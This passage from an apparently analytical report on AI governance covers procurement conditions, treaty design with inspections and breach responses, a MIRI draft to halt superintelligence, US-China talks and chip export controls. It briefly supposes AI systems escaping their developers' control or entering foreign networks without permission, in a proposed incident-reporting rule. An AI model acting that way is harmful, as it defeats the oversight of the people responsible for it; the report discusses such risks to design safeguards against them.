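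I think the Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else, and Lin also said it could choose its supplier. An army needs to know before an operation what its equipment will do. But that doesn't justify trying to cut a company off from customers with no connection to the military. The two restrictions are also narrower than most safety limits in this report, because they concern what a customer may do with a model rather than whether the developer can control it.

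The effect on competition is still worrying. In the two-firm example, a firm gains 4 by dropping its limits. A contract worth 3 that is open only to a firm without limits raises that gain to 7. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

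A regime that relies on purchasing must therefore bind the buyer too. The sample clause could add that the buyer will not ask the supplier to turn off a listed safeguard, except through a published process for trusted users. A law could also limit the grounds for excluding a supplier and require a hearing first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, says the dispute could not have taken this form in Europe. EU procurement law lists the grounds on which authorities may exclude a bidder, though it exempts some defense purchases.

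### One product or two

A buyer's safety condition does the most good if suppliers apply it to everything they sell. Experience with cloud computing gives reason to doubt that they will. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has checked the security of cloud services for US federal agencies. Amazon and Microsoft built separate government clouds for the most sensitive work, though they also got parts of their ordinary services authorized. Google relied more on raising its general cloud to the required standard.

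In 2024, the White House budget office instructed FedRAMP not to encourage companies to create separate products for the government. The office evidently thought the program had been doing so. These examples don't show how much FedRAMP improved security for other customers, because the companies also had commercial reasons to improve it.

AI companies can separate their products even more easily. Anthropic already offers Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users whose safeguards differ from those of its commercial models. Claude also received FedRAMP's highest level of authorization in June 2025, but that certifies how well a cloud service protects data, not how safely its developer deploys AI.

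Purchasing rules have changed wider markets when making one product for all customers was cheaper than making two. In 1993, President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star efficiency standard, and most new computers soon met it, at little cost to manufacturers. In a 2014 study of Californian cities, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that rules requiring green public buildings also led private developers to build more green buildings, apparently in part because local suppliers had gained the necessary skills. Better methods for testing AI could spread in this way, but monitoring that uses 20% extra compute probably won't, because a supplier saves money whenever it turns the monitoring off for other customers.

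### Waivers, paperwork and other customers

Agencies don't always follow their own purchasing rules. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use. One agency used 90 unauthorized services, and the other 14 used a total of 157.

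Waivers weaken the incentive for suppliers as well. If an unconstrained firm can expect to win 30% of the contract's value through waivers, the p × L needed in the two-firm example rises from 1 to 1.9. Waivers also make false claims harder to punish. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a requirement probably doesn't matter enough to support a fraud case if the government keeps paying after learning of the breach. A waiver should therefore be public, expire within a few months and need approval from someone other than the official who wants the product.

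A supplier can also meet a condition on paper without meeting it in practice. The GSA draft let companies use their existing commercial documents to show compliance, and most purchasing officers can't tell whether a safety report is any good. One specialized body, such as CAISI, could test each model for all agencies, which would cost less and produce better tests than having each agency do its own.

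Many purchases fall outside the rules. Vought's memorandum doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or common commercial products with some AI built in. It also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work, so a company could write an agency's software with an unconstrained model without having to show how the model's developer runs it.

Some deployers don't need public contracts. A chatbot company can earn its money from consumers, and people can download an open-weight model without signing anything. Like insurance requirements, purchasing conditions can't reach a developer that uses its best model only for its own research. Foreign companies that already can't sell to American agencies have no American public contracts to lose, and a government that builds its own AI would be setting conditions for itself.

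## Negotiating a treaty that survives a breach

One government can't regulate the AI that another government runs, but the two can agree to certain limits. In a treaty, each state consents to inspection before anyone has accused it of anything, and the states agree in advance how to respond to a breach. The two-firm example applies equally to two states.

A treaty may also lower enmity, represented by e in the race model. When μ = 1 and neither of two teams knows anyone's capability, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's chosen safety level from 0.5 to 1 (full safety).

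No court can force a powerful state to comply with a treaty, and some company or agency will probably exceed a limit during the treaty's lifetime. Drafters therefore have to plan for a breach when they write every clause, including those that seem unrelated to penalties.

### Members, duties and national law

A treaty needs a rule on which states must ratify it before it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it still isn't in force because several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only 11 ratifications, provided those states used at least two-thirds of the chemicals, and it took effect in January 1989. An AI treaty could take effect once its members included the United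 States and China and together hosted 80% of known frontier chips, so that no minor state could delay it.

A treaty should impose a duty that rivals can check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, and if it did, they would have to judge what a laboratory intended. A cap on training compute avoids that problem because it applies regardless of intent. The duty should also cover everyone under a state's control, including its armed forces, or the state will move the forbidden work to a military base.

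Companies don't sign treaties, so each member country has to pass laws that bind them. Those laws need to set up a register of chips, give officials the power to stop a training run, and penalize companies that refuse to comply. The American state laws give officials no power to stop a run, so the United States couldn't yet carry out a treaty that required that power. Members of the Montreal Protocol found a similar gap when smugglers began selling the banned chemicals, and in 1997 they agreed to license all imports and exports of the chemicals the treaty controls.

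American law also affects how long a promise lasts. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama made the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program this way, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018.

### Inspectors and secrets

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union built a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Other members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, so it ran very little risk of having to explain itself. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Even inspectors might have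 missed the program, since a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" almost anywhere, but none has done so since the treaty took effect in 1997, because a challenge amounts to a public accusation. New START, a nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, avoided this problem by letting the United States and Russia each make 18 short-notice inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. An AI treaty should therefore let each side make a fixed number of visits a year to undeclared places without giving reasons. A visit prompted by a spy's tip would look like any other, which would also protect the source.

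Inspections could not protect New START from the collapse in relations between the United States and Russia. The two countries stopped inspection visits in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

States will admit inspectors only if they can still protect their legitimate secrets. New START let the host drape covers over the warheads on a missile, so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The trusted clusters that release only "match" or "no match" would protect AI models in the same way. The treaty should also forbid members from using inspections for espionage. UN inspectors in Iraq lost much of their standing in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used their mission to spy on the Iraqi government.

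### Disputes and breaches

In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and no neutral body could decide who was right. The dispute continued until the United States left the treaty in 2019.

An AI treaty needs a faster procedure that separates decisions about facts from decisions about penalties. A panel of engineers from states outside the dispute could have 30 days to decide whether a breach occurred. The member states would then choose a response from a list in the treaty, and the accused state would have no vote.

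Ending the treaty is a poor response to a breach. If inspectors wrongly accuse somebody in 5% of years and every accusation ends the treaty, two honest states have a 40% chance of losing it within a decade. Suspending the limits for a while does less damage. Suppose state A breaks them for a year and gains 4. With probability p, B finds out and drops its own limits for k years, during which both states earn 4 a year instead of 10. The threat deters A if

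p × 6 × k > 4.

If p is 0.25, the suspension has to last three years. If p is 0.8, one year is enough, so better inspection allows milder punishment. But suspension also costs the innocent state 6 a year and sets both states racing. A better treaty would withhold something that only the offender loses, such as new chips or the licenses for chips under joint control, and keep suspension in reserve.

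Some treaties have survived serious breaches. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't allow one. The United States stayed in the treaty but made the radar's removal a condition for a new agreement on long-range weapons. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to demolish the radar. In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it could not meet its deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting CFCs. They restricted its CFC exports and arranged money to convert its factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000.

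Both cases took five or six years to resolve, far longer than a forbidden training run would last, so an AI treaty needs an interim measure. On the first day of a dispute, the panel could order the state to disconnect the suspect chips from each other. The state could reconnect them if the panel found no breach.

### Amendment and withdrawal

Ratifying an amendment can take years. The Montreal Protocol avoids this delay by letting a two-thirds majority tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification, but adding a new chemical still requires each state's consent. In 1987, the members agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals. By 1992, they had decided that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996.

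An AI treaty could use the same division. A technical committee could adjust a compute cap by majority vote, while new kinds of control, such as limits on research, would need ratification. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the cap has to fall by about 24% every three months to keep blocking models with that ability. States may fear that a majority will tighten the cap until it hurts them, so the treaty could limit how much the committee may lower it in a year.

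Most arms treaties let a state leave after three or six months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A state with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within days of leaving. A long notice period therefore helps only if the inspectors stay and the chips remain in small groups until it ends. The treaty should also require a departing state to return chips it received because it was a member, although other states would have trouble enforcing that.

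### Three designs

These clauses can fit into very different treaties.

| | United States and China first | Trading club | Universal convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The two leading AI powers | States that make chips and chipmaking equipment | Any state that wants to negotiate |
| Why others join | Pressure from both powers, and access to AI services | Access to chips | A vote on the rules |
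| Closest precedent | Nuclear arms treaties | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
| Response to a breach | The other power suspends its limits or withholds goods | Members stop supplying the offender | Usually a debate, which the offender's allies can block |
| Main weakness | Depends on one relationship | Drives excluded states to make their own chips | Slow, and often vague |

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a club can work. Its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. They later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they were following the rules were exempt. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these provisions made the treaty work, because staying outside meant losing trade.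 Members seldom had to apply the bans because almost every state joined, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

A fund that has paid developing countries more than $4 billion to make the change also helped. China and India joined only after the other members had agreed to create it. Chemical companies helped too, by finding affordable substitutes. AI has no such easy substitute, because a less capable model is worth less to an army or a company that competes with others.

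Other countries could also detect breaches of the ozone treaty by measuring the air, an unusual method that would not reveal a forbidden training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

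*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a universal convention and borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. I would instead start with the United States and China, because the more states negotiate, the more of them can demand exceptions. I would also include the Montreal Protocol's trade clause from the first day. States that stayed outside would then lose their chip supply, and the two powers would have to accept the same rules they imposed on others.

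### A draft to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal of this kind from MIRI, the research institute that campaigns for a halt. Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Existing models would stay in use. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and other powerful states could join later.

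| What a developer wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Train with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Train with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together | Only in a monitored facility |

The ban starts at one hundredth of the compute threshold in the American state laws, so it would forbid anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

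At the chip speed from the earlier examples, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the two limits work well together at first. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then three years later the same 16 chips could reach that ability in about 67 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the necessary compute about sevenfold.

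States would verify the limits by finding existing chips, tracking new ones and giving inspectors continuous physical access. To enforce the research ban, they would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with people able to do the banned research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people.

They take states outside the agreement very seriously. They estimate that an American pause might give Chinese companies six months to catch up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone else reached the frontier. The members would offer outsiders security and access to AI services. If a state refused, they would deny it chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions, and finally "disrupt" dangerous projects by other means. That wording leaves room for sabotage and perhaps for military force, which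 is hardly conceivable against the United States or China. If either founder broke the agreement, the council could do little without that founder's consent.

Several objections deserve an answer, and the draft takes up most of them.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. By that reasoning, a leader who shared their estimate would sign, but one who puts the chance at 0.1%, or who expects a rival to cheat, could still refuse.

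Restrictions on research and lists of researchers would also suit an authoritarian government. The draft's reply is that superintelligence could concentrate far more power, perhaps in one to ten people. I think this should persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon. Anyone who doesn't would be accepting surveillance now to avoid a danger they consider remote, so the research ban needs an expiry date and an independent court.

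Existing chips are a more serious technical problem. Scher and colleagues concede that if a state openly broke with the agreement, it might build a dangerous system before anyone could stop it. The 2015 deal with Iran was meant to leave about a year between deciding to build a bomb and having enough material for one. A state with a million connected chips could exceed the draft agreement's limit a hundredfold in three days, so sanctions would come too late. Keeping the chips in small, separate groups would give other states more time to respond, because the state would have to rewire its data centers first.

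The draft also assumes that the models in use when the agreement begins are safe enough to keep running. It says that if models could already speed up AI research substantially, states would have to control their use as well as their training. METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that models may have reached that point. Controlling use would require inspecting far more of what ordinary companies do, which governments would find much harder to accept.

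### Europe's broader and softer convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, took the opposite approach. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed immediately, but China did not. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban.

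| | MIRI's draft | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Stay below fixed compute limits | Protect rights by suitable national measures |
| Private companies | Same limits as governments | Each state chooses how to address their risks |
| Military and national security uses | Covered | National defense excluded, and states may exempt national security |
| Checking | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | States report to a conference of members |
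| Response to a breach | Sanctions and stronger measures | Discussion and negotiation |

A government that reports honestly can satisfy the convention while its companies race. The convention still helps people wronged by a public authority's use of AI, since members must provide effective remedies. But it doesn't change the payoffs in the two-firm example, because it sets no definite limit and no penalty for breaching one.

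### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers, the United States and China, are discussing much smaller promises. Their leaders agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Officials held the first session in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026).

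Later that month, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

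Before the November meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the only talks that month.

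Trump and Xi agreed to one pledge on military AI, which Bessent described the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but not the second. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower and clearer agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

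Trump also told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

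The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements don't specify who would staff it, which incidents count or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

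An agreement from 1971 shows how to fill such gaps. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An AI version could look like this:

| Undefined today | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| What counts | An AI system enters a network in the other country without permission, or its developer loses control of it |
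| How fast | Within 24 hours of discovery, even if the cause is unknown |
| Who answers | Named officers on duty at all hours in both capitals |
| What the alert contains | Time, affected systems, known behavior and steps to stop it |
| What follows | A reply within six hours, and no retaliation in cyberspace while both sides investigate |

The US government would find it difficult to honor the second row. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only days later, and the incident reports that California requires within 15 days go to the state. The US government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel depends on a national reporting law.

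A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### The pace of arms talks

Even agreeing to negotiate can take years. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

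A compute cap written today would probably be badly out of date by then. The conference works by consensus, so any state can delay all the others. Negotiations can go faster, though. A smaller group of governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer. Its first version was weak, and the members strengthened it later.

### Whether rivals can agree

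Scher and colleagues believe that a shared danger can lead rivals to cooperate, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its makers as much as everyone else. The Cold War partly supports this, since the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors into their missile bases even while they pointed thousands of warheads at each other. Bessent similarly said of the Shenzhen pledge that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

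Others think the rivalry is too strong for a treaty. Bessent also called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and Washington tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments therefore disagree about the forum and have not yet discussed any limits. Sceptics can also cite the Soviet biological weapons program, which grew after the ban.

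That program is stronger evidence against treaties without inspection than against treaties with rivals. But the sceptics are right about the present. A government that expects to win the race and survive has prisoner's dilemma preferences, and a summit won't change them. If both governments came to think that winning could be as dangerous as losing, they would be in an assurance game, where reliable inspection might be enough to sustain a treaty. Sharing test results could help bring them to that view by giving both the same evidence.

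A third group would begin with modest steps. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want the American and Chinese governments to get used to talking before an emergency. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Former American officials told Chow that Washington should take part in talks because it would gain insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, but that prospect may lead Chinese officials to say little.

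Small steps don't always lead to larger ones. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but in many years fewer than half have done so. Steps that test whether inspection works are the most likely to lead further. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify compliance with the limit in a treaty signed in 1974 but never ratified. Both governments ratified it in 1990. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could agree to a similar experiment in which each side's engineers try to verify a harmless training run in one of the other side's small data centers.

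## Penalising those who stay outside

A deployer that refuses to join an agreement can run unconstrained systems and take customers from members that follow the limits. The members can respond by withholding something the outsider needs, as countries in the Montreal Protocol did when they stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members.

### A penalty the target can avoid

In the two-firm example, an outsider whose rival is constrained earns 14 if it operates without limits and 10 if it accepts them. Suppose the group can make the outsider lose 5 for staying outside.

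| Penalty | Outsider keeps limits | Outsider drops limits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | Drop them |
| 5, whatever the outsider does | 5 | 9 | Drop them |
| 5, only if the outsider drops its limits | 10 | 9 | Keep them |

The general penalty hurts the outsider but doesn't change its best choice. A company that can't buy chips because it is Chinese has no reason to adopt safety limits, since adopting them wouldn't restore its access. It may even cut precautions to catch up. Such a penalty also tends to increase enmity, which lowers safety in every version of the race model.

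General denial might still help by slowing the runner-up, which could give the leader time for precautions, as supporters of export controls often argue. When the teams in that model know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer risks as its lead grows. But each American company also races against other American companies, and restrictions on China don't widen its lead over them.

The outsider must also believe that compliance will end the penalty. If a penalty L is already in force and the outsider sees a chance r that compliance would lift it, compliance pays only when

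r × L > 4.

If r is 0.5, L must exceed 8, twice what it would need to be if relief were certain.

The United States has given its targets reasons to doubt such promises. In 1974, Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on free emigration. Russia met that condition in the 1990s, but Congress didn't repeal the restriction for Russia until 2012. In 2018, the United States brought back sanctions on Iran while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping the nuclear deal.

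Sanctions have a better record when their demands are modest. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 204 uses of sanctions and judged that they at least partly succeeded in about half the cases that sought a modest policy change, but in only about three in ten of those meant to weaken a rival's military. The political scientist Robert Pape had criticized an earlier edition for crediting sanctions with results that military force had achieved, so these rates may be too high. Even so, a demand to run listed safeguards is more likely to succeed than a demand to stop competing in AI.

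### What a group can withhold

| Withheld | Who controls it | How fast it acts | How the target can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments that license exports, above all the United States | Months to years, because delivered chips keep working | Smuggled, rented or home-made chips |
| Cloud computing | Cloud companies and their governments | Hours to days | Another provider, or a front company |
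| Model access | The developer or its government | Minutes to hours | Another model, or accounts under false names |
| Customers | Market regulators, app stores and large buyers | Days to months | The home market and neutral countries |
| Finance | Banks, investors and finance ministries | Days for a frozen account, years for lost investment | State money and domestic investors |
| Staff | Governments, through visas and work rules | Days for foreign experts, years for new graduates | Its own universities, or recruits from elsewhere |

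Cutting off chips is too slow to stop a breach in progress. If a country's computing power would otherwise double every year, then after one year a complete cut-off leaves it with half the computing power it would have had, and after two years a quarter. But 30,000 chips already in the country can complete a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days. Cloud companies can stop a run on rented chips the same day, if they know who the customer is. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recommends requiring them to verify their customers' identities, as banks must.

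A rule on cloud computing has to apply based on who the developer is, rather than where the data centre is. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips there without bringing any into China, and planned to take the finished models home.

Controls on staff and money have also been broad. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and foreign equipment makers withdrew staff within days. Since January 2025, it has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 operations. That ban applies even to developers that add safeguards.

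### A graduated response

A group that goes straight to full denial has no further penalty to threaten, and does great harm if it is wrong. Groups should publish a sequence like this one before anyone is under suspicion.

| Stage | Evidence needed | What the group does | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | One credible sign, such as a whistleblower's statement | Asks for named records within 7 days | Records that explain the sign |
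| Warning | Missing records, or an explanation that fails | States the suspected breach and the penalty that will follow | Repair the fault and admit an evaluator within 14 days |
| Partial suspension | A second, independent sign, or refusal of inspection | Stops new chips and rented computing for the model in question | 30 days of verified compliance |
| Full suspension | Proof, such as a log or a mismatched hash | Stops all cloud computing, model access and sales in member countries | 90 days of verified compliance |
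| Full denial | A proven breach that continues during suspension | Adds finance, staff and chipmaking equipment | Full inspection, then relief in steps |

A second sign greatly strengthens the evidence of a breach. Suppose a fifth of outside deployers are breaking the rule, and a given sign appears at 80% of those and 10% of the others. A deployer that shows one sign has a 67% chance of being in breach. If it shows two such signs, and they are independent, the chance is 94%.

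Outsiders haven't agreed to inspection, so early evidence has to come from satellites, staff, shipping records and tests of publicly sold models. A deployer may refuse an inspector for reasons unrelated to safety, so refusal alone should lead only to partial suspension. In an emergency the group could suspend a deployer immediately, but the suspension should lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel confirms the evidence. Relief should also be automatic once an evaluator reports that the target has met the condition, because requiring another political vote would lower r.

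### What American export controls can show

The United States runs the largest existing program for denying AI resources to a rival. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for national security reasons, above all to limit China's military uses of AI. Safety limits on Chinese models have played no part in the program. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The program is therefore good evidence of how well a large state can withhold chips, but not of whether withholding them until a rival accepts safety limits makes anyone safer.

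Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the best public estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total computing power. At the chip speed from the earlier examples, that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in less than five days.

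Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or left legal supply chains, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses, especially about the share of smuggling that comes to light, for which Epoch AI's middle guess was 25%, in a range from 10% to 80%.

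Other estimates differ, partly because they cover different periods. The think tank CNAS (2025) put the figure for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about the power that 1.5 million H100s draw. That figure probably includes chips from 2026, and it relies partly on private data that outsiders can't check.

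Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries count trade differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling. The nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found diverted chips in six months of government records and believes its count is almost certainly too low.

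### The 2026 prosecutions

The largest case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion worth to a company that passed them on to China, though they state in the indictment only that $510 million worth arrived. In October, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Wally Liaw, the company's co-founder, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

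The same month, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over servers worth more than $300 million (Law360, *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In December, prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao, who heads a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert Nvidia servers (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that Shao's company makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

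Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to count chips after a sale. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

These cases punish the people who move the chips. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, and the developer that ends up with them mostly just pays more for some of its chips, perhaps one and a half to two times the normal price. Prosecuting smugglers raises that price, but a developer can pay it and still run its models without limits.

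Some routes are legal. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS investigation found some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

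In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that covers chip sales to outside data centers abroad and requires licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is meant to stop China from using American technology through overseas data centers (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Suppliers and lenders reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put loans for related projects on hold.

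### The December 2026 bills

Congress is close to making the controls stricter. On December 9, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defense bill contained three export-control acts and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. The Chip Security Act, which would make exporters keep track of chips abroad, is one of them. The others restrict what China can buy:

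- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. The companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

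The package would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, according to CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026). That would close the largest legal gap. But none of the reported terms would relax a restriction for a Chinese developer that adopted safety limits, so the bills would strengthen a general penalty without making it conditional on safety practices.

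Export controls also cost the countries that impose them. Faisal reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, and that Nvidia made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill. A safety regime would face the same pressure from suppliers, and its members would need to agree in advance how to share the losses.

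A powerful target can also retaliate. In September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, and within weeks the two governments suspended both measures for a year. When the three current acts first entered the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called such curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

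### Whether the controls slow China down

The controls have made computing power harder to get in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Chinese buyers also pay smugglers a premium for banned chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips were as good.

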